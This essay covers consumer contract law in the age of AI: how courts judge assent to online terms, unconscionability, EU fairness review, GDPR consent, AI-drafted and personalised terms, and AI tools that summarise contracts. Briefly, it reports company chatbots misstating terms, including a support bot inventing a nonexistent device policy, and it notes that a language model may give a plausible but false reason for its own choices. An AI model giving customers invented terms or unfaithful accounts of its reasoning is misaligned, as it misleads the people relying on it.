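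In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), a case about two customers who had bought home security equipment and started a trial of an alarm-monitoring service. The court found that neither the checkout screen nor a later form created a contract. The grey notice at checkout was too faint, and the later form said customers agreed to the terms "by submitting this number" but labelled the button "Next". One customer had also seen a further form and accepted that it bound him to arbitration, so his whole case went to an arbitrator, while the other customer's did not. The decision is not binding precedent, but it shows that one extra screen can determine whether a customer has to arbitrate.

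The same rules apply to AI companies. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, describes an October ruling on the sign-up page for the chatbot Grok. The user had clicked the second of four sign-up buttons, and the notice about the terms was at the very bottom of the screen. The trial court agreed that someone opening an account would expect terms, but held that this user had no reason to read on after finding the button he wanted.

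The courts decided all these cases on how the page presented the terms. None depended on whether the customer understood arbitration or would have refused it. A company can usually fix the problem by putting "By clicking Continue, you agree to the Terms" in readable type beside a button labelled "Continue". That makes the contract much easier to enforce, but it probably makes little difference to what customers know, since in Marotta-Wurgler's study hardly any more people read the terms even when a click was required.

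The act of assent must also come from the right person. Law360's *Uber Text Doesn't Bind Guest Rider To Arbitrate, DC Circ. Says* reports that Uber could not force an injured passenger into arbitration when his wife had requested the ride and he had never opened an account. When software clicks "agree" on someone's instructions, further questions arise under the law of agency.

### Terms that change later

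Companies also change their terms after customers have joined. In the Ninth Circuit case *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc.* (2026), two women alleged that stalkers had used Tile's tracking devices to follow them. Both had accepted earlier versions of Tile's terms. In October 2023 Tile emailed its account holders a link to new terms and said that anyone who used its apps from 26 November would be agreeing to them.

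Tile announced its new terms by email. Melissa Broad found the email in her spam folder in January 2024, when she went looking for it. The other woman, who sued as Jane Doe, never knew that Tile had sent it. The court held that both women had accepted the new terms, Broad by opening Tile's app and Doe by downloading it in March 2024 to search for her alleged stalker's tracker.

The judges reasoned that account holders should expect updates at the address they registered. The email had a clear subject line and an obvious link, and the judges did not require it to mention that the arbitration clause had changed. Tile could also have shown a pop-up in the app, and the lack of any other notice counted against it, but not enough to change the result. Tile's earlier terms had promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section unless the user "expressly" agreed. The court treated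 using the app after the email as express agreement, which is a very loose reading of the word. The ruling is not binding precedent, and the judges said a mass email will not always be enough.

Five months later, a different Ninth Circuit panel ruled the other way in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026). Scott Rickes's employer had sent him four emails about an arbitration agreement. Its records did not show that he had opened any of them, and he stayed in his job without opting out. The judges held that this was not assent. One can reconcile the cases on the basis that Doe did something the email had defined as acceptance, whereas Rickes just kept working. The distinction is thin, though, since there was no evidence that either of them had seen the emails.

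A pop-up makes it likelier that the user at least sees a notice, though not that they agree to anything. In a New York case that Goldman also discusses, a user of the social network X had clicked "Got it" on a notice about updated terms, and the court held him to a clause on where he could sue. Goldman doubts that "Got it" signals acceptance, and suspects that a competent lawyer might have won the point. (The user represented himself.)

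### Terms too unfair to enforce

Even when a customer has agreed to a contract, an American court can refuse to enforce a term that is "unconscionable", or grossly unfair. In the classic case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a shop in Washington sold household goods on credit. Under its contract, customers did not own any item until they had paid off everything they had bought. Ora Lee Williams fell behind after buying a stereo, and the shop tried to take back all her purchases since 1957. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the contract was unconscionable. It described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice on one side, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other.

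Lawyers call the lack of choice procedural unconscionability and the harshness of the terms substantive unconscionability. Small print, surprise, pressure and a refusal to bargain are evidence of the procedural kind. Courts generally require both, but California and many other states use a sliding scale, so less procedural unfairness is enough when the terms are very harsh. Almost every standard-form contract has some procedural unfairness because the customer could not change it, so most disputes depend on how harsh the term is.

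The trial judge in the Tile case held the earlier arbitration clause partly unconscionable because it covered claims about what other people did with Tile's devices. A woman who had once opened an account would have had to arbitrate a claim about a stranger's tracker. But the new terms gave the arbitrator the power to decide which disputes belonged in arbitration. Once the Ninth Circuit held that the two women had accepted those terms, it left all the remaining issues to the arbitrator. Customers can ask a court to strike down that provision, but these women did not make that argument.

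In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court also limited the doctrine, holding that federal arbitration law stops California from treating most bans on class actions in consumer arbitration clauses as unconscionable. Class actions allow many customers with small claims to sue together, and without them hardly anyone will spend thousands of dollars to challenge a $30 charge.

### The Restatement of Consumer Contracts

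The American Law Institute spent about ten years on a Restatement of consumer contract law, which its members approved in 2022. The three main drafters were Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, whose research on unread licences appears above. Courts often follow Restatements, though they do not have to.

The drafters proposed that standard terms become part of the contract fairly easily, provided that the business gave consumers reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable chance to review them before agreeing to the transaction. In exchange, courts would scrutinize their contents more actively, using the doctrine of unconscionability and rules against deception. The drafters reasoned that if hardly anyone reads the terms, stricter rules about presentation would cost businesses money and give consumers little.

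Consumer advocates accepted most of the evidence on whether people read terms but rejected the conclusion. More than twenty state attorneys general opposed the draft in 2019. A group of professors including Adam Levitin and Nancy Kim argued that it replaced agreement to terms with mere notice of them. The difference matters in cases like Chabolla's, where the majority asked whether she had assented to the terms as well as to buying the classes. Critics also doubted that courts would police terms as promised, since courts rarely find terms unconscionable and many disputes go to arbitration instead. Business groups disliked the draft too, partly because they feared that courts would police terms.

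The drafters had counted hundreds of decisions to show that courts already followed their rules, and much of the dispute was about that count. Levitin's group and Gregory Klass, another contracts scholar, re-read many of the cases and disagreed with the drafters about what the courts had decided. As policy, the trade works only if judges strike down bad terms often enough to make up for easier assent. The evidence on reading supports the drafters' doubts about notice, but it can't show that judges will do this.

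### Europe's test of fairness

The European Union's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive gives courts a stronger version of that second half. It covers terms that a business has not individually negotiated with a consumer. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and duties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, even if they read it and clicked "I agree". The rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term.

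In *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the EU's Court of Justice explained how to judge good faith. A court should ask whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably have assumed that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. The test replaces the consumer's actual consent with the consent that a consumer with some bargaining power would have given. An annex to the Directive lists terms that may be unfair, including some clauses that force consumers into arbitration and clauses that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. A court applying these rules would have scrutinized Tile's update more closely.

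Courts cannot review the price or the main subject of the contract in this way if the business stated them in plain, intelligible language. This rule resembles Llewellyn's distinction between the few terms customers consider and the rest of the form.

The requirement of plain language applies to every written term, and the Court of Justice reads it strictly. In *Kásler* (2014), a Hungarian couple had a loan in Swiss francs. The bank used one exchange rate when it converted the loan and a less favourable one for the repayments. The Court said that a term must be grammatically clear and must also let an average consumer work out what it will cost them. This test also assumes a hypothetical, attentive consumer, so a term can pass even if the actual customer never opens the document. People who don't read the terms therefore depend on the fairness test for protection.

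National judges must raise the unfairness of a term themselves when they have the necessary facts, even if the consumer hasn't raised it. They generally cannot replace an unfair term with a milder version, because a business would then risk little by trying the harsh one first. If the judge explains that a term is unfair and the consumer wants to keep it anyway, the court must respect that choice. The consumer then makes an informed decision about the term, but only during a lawsuit and with a judge's help.

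The United Kingdom kept much the same test in its Consumer Rights Act 2015. The Act extends the test to negotiated terms and exempts price terms from review only if they are prominent as well as clear. The English courts treat assent and fairness as separate steps. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a woman playing an online lottery game saw matching numbers that seemed to give her a £1 million prize. The operator said this was a software error and she had won £10. The Court of Appeal held that she had accepted the game's rules by clicking a button. It then reviewed the rules under the consumer law of the time and found them fair.

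### One click and two kinds of consent

Under the GDPR, consent to data use must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company must be able to prove it obtained consent, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. By contrast, people who have accepted a contract usually can't cancel it whenever they like.

Suppose a running app's sign-up page is plain white, with a box for an email address and one large "Create account" button. The words "By clicking 'Create account', you agree to our Terms of Service and Privacy Policy" appear directly above the button in readable type, with blue links. According to the privacy policy, the company will use the runner's location history to target advertising.

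This page would very probably create a contract in California. It is uncluttered, the notice is next to the button, its wording matches the button's label, and people expect an account to come with terms. As consent to the advertising, the same click fails on several grounds:

- It is not specific, because one click covers the account, the contract and the advertising.
- It is hardly informed, because the page never mentions location or advertising.
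- It is ambiguous, because a person who clicks "Create account" has shown only that they want an account.
- It is probably not freely given, because the runner can't have the account without the advertising, which the app doesn't need in order to record a run.

A separate, unticked box labelled "Use my location history to show me personalised ads" would come much closer to valid consent, if people could leave it unticked and still get the account. The company does not need consent for every use of data, because the GDPR has other legal grounds. For example, the company can use the email address to run the account because the contract requires it.

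The Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in *Orange Romania* (2020). A mobile phone company's customers had signed contracts stating that they consented to the company keeping copies of their identity documents, but sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customers signed. The Court held that such a contract does not prove valid consent to the copying, even though the customers had signed up for a phone service.

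The GDPR's standard comes closer to meaningful consent, particularly because it requires a real chance to refuse. But "informed" mostly means that the company supplied the right information clearly, and nobody tests whether the person understood it. Someone who ticks the separate box out of habit has met the legal standard without understanding much more than Chabolla did.

### Why enforce terms that nobody read?

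Courts and scholars usually give three reasons for holding people to unread terms. One is reliance. A seller sees only the click, ships the goods, and needs to know that the deal is binding. This is a good reason to enforce the sale and the price, but a weaker one to enforce the fine print, because a seller with thousands of customers knows that almost none of them have read it. AT&T, for example, could hardly claim that it relied on customers' agreement to an arbitration clause when it had taken care that they wouldn't read it.

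In American law, under section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a term in a standard form is not part of the agreement if the business had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal had they known the term was there. Courts have applied the rule mainly to insurance policies, and only a few states, notably Arizona, have made much use of it. Wider use would make the objective theory better reflect what businesses know about their customers.

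The second reason is low transaction costs. In *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997), a couple ordered a computer by phone and found the terms in the box. The court enforced the terms, including an arbitration clause, because the couple had kept the computer beyond the 30 days allowed for returns. The judges said that making sales staff read legal documents aloud over the phone would help nobody. That is surely right, but refusing to enforce an unread clause can keep transaction costs just as low. Without the arbitration clause, the ordinary law on where people can sue would apply, and nobody would have to read that either. Defenders can reply that arbitration saves companies money, which they pass on in lower prices. That may be true of some terms, but it is a claim about a term's effects, so evidence that people clicked to accept the term can't settle it.

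The third reason is that courts can strike out abusive terms later, so customers can safely leave the fine print unread. This best answers the objection that notice is not understanding, because courts can protect customers who never understood the terms. But someone has to bring the term before a judge. In the EU, consumer organisations and public authorities can challenge unfair terms without waiting for a customer to sue. In the United States, public authorities can also sue, but a company can often include a term that lets it choose who hears customers' complaints about the other terms, and that term binds customers who haven't read it.

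## What changes when AI writes or tailors the terms?

Contract law mostly assumes that a company writes one set of terms and offers it to everyone. A judge can then examine the text, a journalist can criticise it, and a consumer group can challenge it on behalf of all customers at once. Language models make terms cheap to write and rewrite, and customer data lets a company offer different people different deals. Nearly all measurements of tailored deals concern prices, and researchers know far less about tailored cancellation rights or limits on liability.

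### How a language model drafts terms

An employee tells the model what they sell, where their customers live and which risks the company wants to avoid, and often pastes in the company's old terms or a competitor's. The model writes the terms piece by piece, choosing likely continuations based on these instructions and on patterns it learned from existing text, including many contracts. The employee can then ask for a German version or a stricter refund clause and get it in seconds. A lawyer may check the result before the company publishes it, but the process doesn't require it.

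Contracts are repetitive, so models imitate them well. Sellers' lawyers wrote most of the consumer terms that a model could have learned from, and those terms, like the software licences discussed earlier, usually favour the seller. Terms written by a model probably favour the seller too.

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) tested four small, cheap models of the kind a company might use for bulk drafting. They prompted the models to write 22 types of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments, and aimed each prompt at one of 34 possible legal failures. A panel of three language models rated 8,869 clauses on nine qualities, such as legal soundness and the allocation of risk. Scores ran from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to cause a lawsuit), and a clause's worst score was its overall rating.

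Consumer clauses did worst. The panel gave 27.2 percent of them a rating of 4, meaning problematic or potentially unenforceable, compared with 22 percent of business clauses and 19.3 percent of government clauses. Typical faults were broad disclaimers, weak remedies for the customer and a right for the company to change the contract on its own. The share of consumer clauses rated 4 or 5 varied a lot by model. It was 14.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and 32.9 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

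These figures don't measure what share of clauses a customer would find unfair in practice. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke failures and counted only each clause's worst score, so a clause with eight perfect scores and a single 4 counts as a 4, although its average is 1.3. The ratings also mix faults that hurt customers with faults that hurt the company, such as a vague clause it could not enforce. The researchers checked only about a tenth of the output by hand, and one of the three judges was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was also being tested. Larger models would probably do better. The study didn't compare the output with lawyers' drafts, so it can't show whether AI makes consumer terms worse than they were.

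A company that publishes AI-drafted terms without checking them will probably include more unenforceable clauses, which can mislead customers about their rights.

### How a company tailors a price or a term

Suppose an airline wants to tailor the price of a seat upgrade. It collects what it knows about each customer, such as past purchases, location and browsing, and perhaps buys more from a data broker. It shows randomly varied prices to a sample of customers and records who buys. From these results it trains a model to estimate q(p, x), the chance that a customer with data x will buy at price p. If an upgrade costs the airline c, it shows each new visitor the price that maximises

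(p − c) · q(p, x).

It then adds the visitor's response to the data and repeats the process.

Tailoring prices to each customer can raise some prices and lower others. In a made-up example, Anna would pay up to $100 for the upgrade, Ben $60 and Carla $35, and upgrades cost the airline nothing. The table shows what each pays if the airline must charge everyone the same price, if its data only lets it tell Anna apart from the other two, and if it knows the most each would pay.

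| | One price | Two groups | Exact knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna pays | $60 | $100 | $100 |
| Ben pays | $60 | $35 | $60 |
| Carla pays | doesn't buy | $35 | $35 |
| Airline's revenue | $120 | $170 | $195 |
| Customers' total gain | $40 | $25 | $0 |

A customer gains the difference between what the upgrade is worth to them and what they pay. With rough data, Ben saves $25 and Carla can afford an upgrade, but Anna loses $40. With exact data, the airline takes the whole gain. Competition would limit this, since Anna could fly with another airline.

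A company could tailor a cancellation period or a liability cap in the same way, by estimating what each version costs it and how many customers it would put off. The result would be worse for customers, because hardly anyone reads these terms. Harsh terms would therefore lose the company few sales, and it would do best with the harshest version a court would enforce. It could offer milder terms only to people whose behaviour suggests that they read contracts, which could remove the pressure that this informed minority is supposed to put on sellers to offer everyone better terms.

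Companies already vary some terms other than price. Insurers and lenders set conditions according to a customer's risk. Some American retailers have used an outside company, The Retail Equation, to score people's returns and refuse some returns, so two shoppers with the same printed returns policy may have different rights in practice. But there seem to be no field experiments on tailored cancellation or liability terms comparable to those on prices.

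### What is known about personalised prices

In the most informative experiment, described in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra randomly varied the subscription prices that the recruitment website ZipRecruiter offered to employers. They used the results to set personalised prices, which they tested on new customers. Personalisation raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best single price. More than 60 percent of customers were better off, but customers as a group were worse off, much as in the two-group example. The customers were businesses, so households might respond differently.

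In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (2025), Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues reached a similar result for taxi rides in Prague. They estimated from real bookings that personalised prices would reduce passengers' total gain by about 2.5 percent while making drivers and the platform better off. Customers could also do worse when only some competitors personalise prices than when all or none do, according to a theoretical study cited in the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

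Much less is known about how often companies do this in ordinary shops. A 2018 European Commission market study, which used shoppers to test 160 e-commerce sites, found price differences for identical products in only 6 percent of comparisons, with a median difference below 1.6 percent. Those figures are old. In early 2025, FTC staff reported that the pricing consultancies they were studying had at least 250 client businesses, but having a consultant doesn't prove that a shop charges individual prices. The FTC's 2026 proposal describes the extent of the practice as "not well understood".

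Better-known examples come from journalists and lawsuits. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, Smalley (2026) describes a reporter who changed his browser's location and found that San Franciscans paid more than people in Phoenix for the same New York hotel rooms. The retailer Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a case about location-based prices in its app, but reports disagree about which location had the lower prices. Smalley reports that the app showed lower prices to people in the car park than in the store, whereas Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes a television at $499 inside and $599 in the car park.

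In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers could supply much of the missing information about this practice.

### More text, changed more often

AI changes terms mainly by making extra versions cheaper to write. A company can now afford separate terms for every product and country, and can revise them whenever a rule or a business plan changes. Drafting costs never did much to limit the length of terms, since one lawyer's work covered millions of customers. Privacy policies grew longer for two decades before language models could write them well.

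Someone with accounts at 20 services that each issue a new 6,000-word agreement every month would need about 96 hours a year to read them all at normal speed. Reading a list of changes would take much less time, but the court in the Tile case did not require one. If companies revise their terms more often and courts keep accepting emailed notice, even a customer who read the original contract carefully will soon be bound by one they have never seen.

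### When no two customers get the same deal

A customer usually notices the price, which is one reason Llewellyn treated it as something people specifically agree to. Personalisation leaves the price visible but makes it less informative. Shoppers who see a hotel room at $240 normally assume that is the hotel's price, and a friend who paid the same is some evidence that they're right. If the hotel bases each person's price on an estimate of what they would pay, the friend's price is little evidence of what anyone else is offered.

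Reviews are also less useful when terms are tailored, because a reviewer who praises a generous cancellation policy may have got it because the company identified her as a valuable customer. Protest becomes harder too. The protest over Facebook's terms spread because every user had the same clause to object to. If each user had different terms, thousands of people would first have to compare documents to find out how they had been treated.

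Tailored terms also make legal challenges harder, though not impossible. An American class action needs questions that the court can answer for the whole group, so a company can argue that every customer had a different contract. Lawyers can respond by challenging the pricing system that all the customers went through. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), by the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a growing number of class actions over companies' use of consumer data to set prices.

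In the European Union, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive would still cover a tailored clause, because you haven't negotiated a term that a company picks for you. The Directive offers much less protection against a tailored price, which courts can't review for fairness if the company states it plainly.

### When the company cannot say why

A pricing model may combine hundreds of facts about a customer. The company can list them but may not know which ones raised the customer's price, especially if an outside consultancy runs the model. Engineers can get a partial answer by changing one fact, such as the postcode, and rerunning the model to see whether the price changes. Asking a language model why it chose a clause is less reliable, since it can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

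The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be enough. But the right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a difference of a few euros on a hotel bill may not qualify.

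A company's failure to explain its terms matters most for consent when the customer could have acted on the explanation. Someone who learns that a company is charging them more because it wrongly believes they are rich can correct the error, but without that explanation they can only accept the offer or leave.

### The case for tailored and AI-written terms

The same tools could improve terms. A company could ask a model to cut its contract to one page, remove clauses that are void in the customer's country and put the surprising ones first. In the music-site experiment, students understood a short summary noticeably better than the full agreement. AI lowers the cost of drafting such a summary, which removes one excuse for not providing it, though the company still has to want customers to understand the terms.

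Personalisation can suit people better as well. A traveller who often cancels could see a refundable fare first, and one who never does could get a discount for giving up that right. In the ZipRecruiter experiment, most customers gained. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, argue that EU law should target identified harms and keep these benefits. They propose a standard "privacy button" for opting out of personalised advertising and offers, and a ban on personalised advertising that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. (Apple, TikTok and Temu were among the companies that supported the project, but the views are the researchers' own.)

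An opt-out would do more for consent than another document because it gives the customer an alternative. It would work only if the ordinary offer were fair. If a company charged $300 to customers who opted out and $250 to everyone else, opting out would cost $50.

### When a chatbot gets the terms wrong

A company's AI may also misstate the company's terms, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the refund case mentioned earlier. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

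The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies, so it did not need to decide whether the chatbot had changed the contract. The airline pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of its website against another.

This decision departs sharply from the duty to read. Not opening a linked page did not defeat Moffatt's claim, because the airline's own chatbot had told him something different from what the page said. His actual understanding mattered, and he had a screenshot showing what the chatbot had told him. The decision does not bind other courts, and a customer without a record of the conversation would find such a claim harder to prove.

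In April 2025, a support bot for the programming tool Cursor told customers that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some customers cancelled before the company corrected the mistake and apologised. The invented term was harsher than the real one, so a customer who accepted it would have given up something they had paid for and might never have complained.

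In a case reported in January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result from the Canadian tribunal. A general-purpose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the promise did not bind the chatbot's provider. The two rulings are compatible because Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own service, whereas people would not expect an AI company to pay them whenever a general-purpose chatbot gives a wrong answer.

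Lawmakers could require companies to warn people that a chatbot may be wrong. New York's legislature passed such a bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it covered all generative AI, including artistic uses, and might violate free-speech protections. In a case like Moffatt's, a general warning could help the company, which could argue that the customer should not have relied on the answer. Holding the company to what its chatbot said gives it a stronger reason to get the terms right than requiring a warning would.

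### Notices about algorithmic prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act makes companies tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. With some exceptions, the company must show this sentence near the price, in capitals: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

The National Retail Federation sued before the law took effect, arguing that such pricing helps customers save money and that the state was forcing shops to display a "misleading and ominous warning" (Konnath, 2025, *Retailers Want New NY Algorithmic Pricing Law Blocked*). A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law became enforceable. The retailers appealed, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the law in February 2026. No ruling has been reported since.

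The legal position could still change. A federal court blocked part of a separate New York law on algorithmic rent-setting, as PYMNTS reports in *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026). In *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, the lawyer Peter Devlin expects laws on personalised prices to face a free-speech test too.

EU law has required a similar notice since 2022, but it does not require the company to say which data it used. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that goes further. Where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same price, a company should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data involved. "Specially selected price" would not be enough, but a company could say that it used the customer's earlier purchases on the same account to estimate what they would pay. The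 FTC took comments until 25 September, and the statement would not itself be binding law.

A notice of this kind has advantages over a privacy policy because it is short, appears when shoppers are deciding, and corrects a mistaken belief that many of them probably hold. It is therefore a good candidate for the targeted warnings that Ayres and Schwartz recommend. The FTC argues that customers who know about the practice can use private browsing, try another shop or decide not to buy.

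People learn little from New York's sentence, though. A traveller who sees it beside a $1,240 hotel bill learns that the hotel used her data, but not whether her price is higher or lower than other people's, or which data affected it. The same words would appear if she were getting a $100 discount. If most sites display the sentence, she will probably stop noticing it, as people do with other routine notices. A line stating that other customers had paid between $1,090 and $1,260 that day would be far more useful, but neither New York nor the FTC asks for one.

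Some governments have decided that disclosure is not enough. *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026) describes a state bill that would prohibit individual prices based on data such as browsing history, income and real-time location. It would still allow loyalty discounts and reductions for groups such as teachers. The legislature passed the bill in June, but Governor Hochul had not yet signed it by mid-November. Smalley lists New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland among the states that already have bans.

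On 12 November, New York City's council approved its own ban by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Seattle's narrower version covers only grocery stores with at least 20 locations and takes effect in September 2027, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity*.

A ban avoids the question of what customers understood, but it can also take away prices that some of them would have preferred. Ben and Carla do as well or better when the airline can tell them apart from Anna, and they might well have accepted the notice.

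## Can an AI that reads contracts make consent informed?

Language models that write terms can also read them. A customer can paste a contract into a chatbot and ask what to worry about, or use an AI reader, a tool built to summarise and assess terms for the person who has to accept them. Non-readers in Plaut and Bartlett's survey complained most about length, and a model can process 6,000 words in seconds. But the summary must be accurate, and the customer must understand it and be able to act on it.

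### How an AI reader works

The tool first has to find the terms. *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?* (Marotta-Wurgler and Stein, 2025) points out that companies have no standard place or format for them. One document also often incorporates others, such as a separate cookie policy. If the tool misses one of these, its summary may read well and still be wrong.

Next, the tool splits the text into clauses and sorts them by subject. For the $3,000 holiday, it would pick out the fare rules, the arbitration clause and the permission to share data. It then compares each clause with what other travel companies offer or with the law, for instance with a list of terms that courts in the traveller's country refuse to enforce. Finally, it writes a summary that starts with whatever matters most to this traveller, such as refunds for someone who may have to cancel.

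*TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2025) describes an AI reader that keeps the original contract on the screen. It summarises each passage in at most 12 words and colours the summary red if the passage favours the company and green if it favours the user. Stronger colours mark the passages most relevant to that user, who can click a summary to see the clause behind it.

*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher, uses the name "smart readers" for these tools, which can simplify legal language, adapt it to the person reading, interpret terms, and rank contracts by quality. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, gives the example of a clause in a tablet's licence headed "Controlling Law and Severability". A language model explained that California law applies unless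 the buyer lives in the UK. A second click brought up an explanation that if a court strikes out part of the licence, the rest survives. The model left out a sentence excluding a United Nations convention on international sales, but hardly any tablet buyer would miss it. Every summary involves choices about what to leave out, and most are harder than this one.

### Arbel and Becher's test

Arbel and Becher (2023), in *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, tested such tools by having cheap but capable models, among them ChatGPT and an early version of Claude, simplify consumer contracts from companies including Netflix, Google and Spotify. The prompt asked for shorter, simpler text that lost no information and kept any necessary legal concepts. They scored the results by word count, reading time, number of difficult words, and readability formulas, which mostly measure the length of words and sentences.

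According to the study's later abstract, the models shortened the contracts by 66.9 percent, cut reading time by 14 minutes and 41 seconds, and made college-level text readable for a fifth-grader (age 10 or 11). An earlier abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen posted in *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, reported a reduction of only 49 percent and did not mention reading time. The difference is most likely due to a change in the mix of models or contracts, because models given similar prompts produced summaries of very different lengths.

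The fifth-grade figure describes only the best model. The original contracts required 10 to 14 years of schooling to read, and Arbel and Becher found that the models lowered this by only 1.47 years on average. Claude-001 lowered it to 5.4 years, while some models made the text harder to read. A customer who picked a model at random would probably have got a much shorter contract that was almost as difficult.

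Arbel himself later criticised readability formulas. In a review of that work for the legal site Jotwell, Shawn Bayern reports that Arbel applied the formulas to millions of consumer contracts and other documents and found the contracts no harder to read than news sites or Wikipedia. The formulas don't measure whether anyone understood the text or whether a simplified sentence is true.

Arbel and Becher therefore also checked the content. They listed 11 "traps" for unwary customers in Spotify's terms. ChatGPT and Claude both caught most of what mattered, but each left things out. When GPT-4 simplified single clauses from other companies, it made some serious mistakes:

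- Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable only as far as the law allows. GPT-4 dropped the qualification, so a customer with a legal right to a refund might not ask for one.
- The Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause preserved the customer's right to complain to government agencies. GPT-4 left this out.
- Airbnb's privacy policy mentioned friend lists among the data involved. GPT-4 left that out too, and its version was misleading about consent to background checks.
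- Amazon's terms put the risk of a failed delivery on the customer. GPT-4 wrote that goods are "yours" once the carrier has them, which few people would take to mean that they pay if the parcel disappears.

The Netflix and Wall Street Journal mistakes hid rights that customers had, and the Airbnb and Amazon mistakes hid risks. Arbel and Becher conclude that the tools can't replace a lawyer but are useful for everyday purchases, where nobody would hire one. It is fair to compare the tools with reading nothing, since that is what most of these customers would otherwise do. But a wrong summary may stop a customer from asking for a refund they might have requested if they had read nothing.

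### Newer tests of accuracy

Later studies have tested whether models can find and interpret particular terms. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein had pairs of law students answer 64 questions about each of 162 privacy policies and the documents attached to them, then put the same questions to GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models did fairly well on simple questions, such as whether the terms banned class actions, but only somewhat better than guessing when several provisions modified each other, as often happens with data sharing and security. In the holiday booking, such a model would probably find the arbitration clause but might misdescribe the data sharing.

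Legal texts pose difficulties that ordinary documents don't. If a contract doesn't mention refunds, for example, the law's default rule applies, so the tool has to account for the law as well as the text. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels*, add that terms often have several valid readings, and that the most common answer to a question of legal interpretation may be "it depends". Easy-to-read summaries tend to leave out that uncertainty.

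A tool can also give too many false warnings. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested models on the financial terms of shopping websites. Given a detailed list of what to look for, GPT-4o caught 96.6 percent of the unfavourable terms but also flagged 34.4 percent of the others. Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, five of them unfavourable. At those rates, the customer would get about 38 warnings, 33 of them false. After further training on labelled examples, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 91.5 percent and wrongly flagged 5.5 percent, which would mean about ten warnings, half of them correct.

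Missed clauses are harder for a customer to notice than false alarms, because the customer is given no passage to check. *ContractEval* (2025) compared 19 models on commercial contracts and measured how often they answered that no relevant clause existed when there was one.

Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these tests, so the tests probably overstate the error rate of a good current tool. OpenAI's o3 had already spotted insurance issues that specialists overlooked. But better models still can't summarise a document they never retrieved, and a cheap shopping app may not use the best model.

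### Do people understand more with an AI reader?

Even when a summary is correct, the customer may not take it in. Huang and colleagues had 20 people read the terms of Reddit and of the shopping site Poshmark for ten minutes each, one with TermSight and the other on an ordinary reading page. Nineteen preferred TermSight, and participants found it easier to use by every measure. But on a six-question quiz they averaged 2.00 correct answers with TermSight and 2.15 without it. They recalled slightly more facts with it, 1.54 against 1.30, but that difference could also be due to chance.

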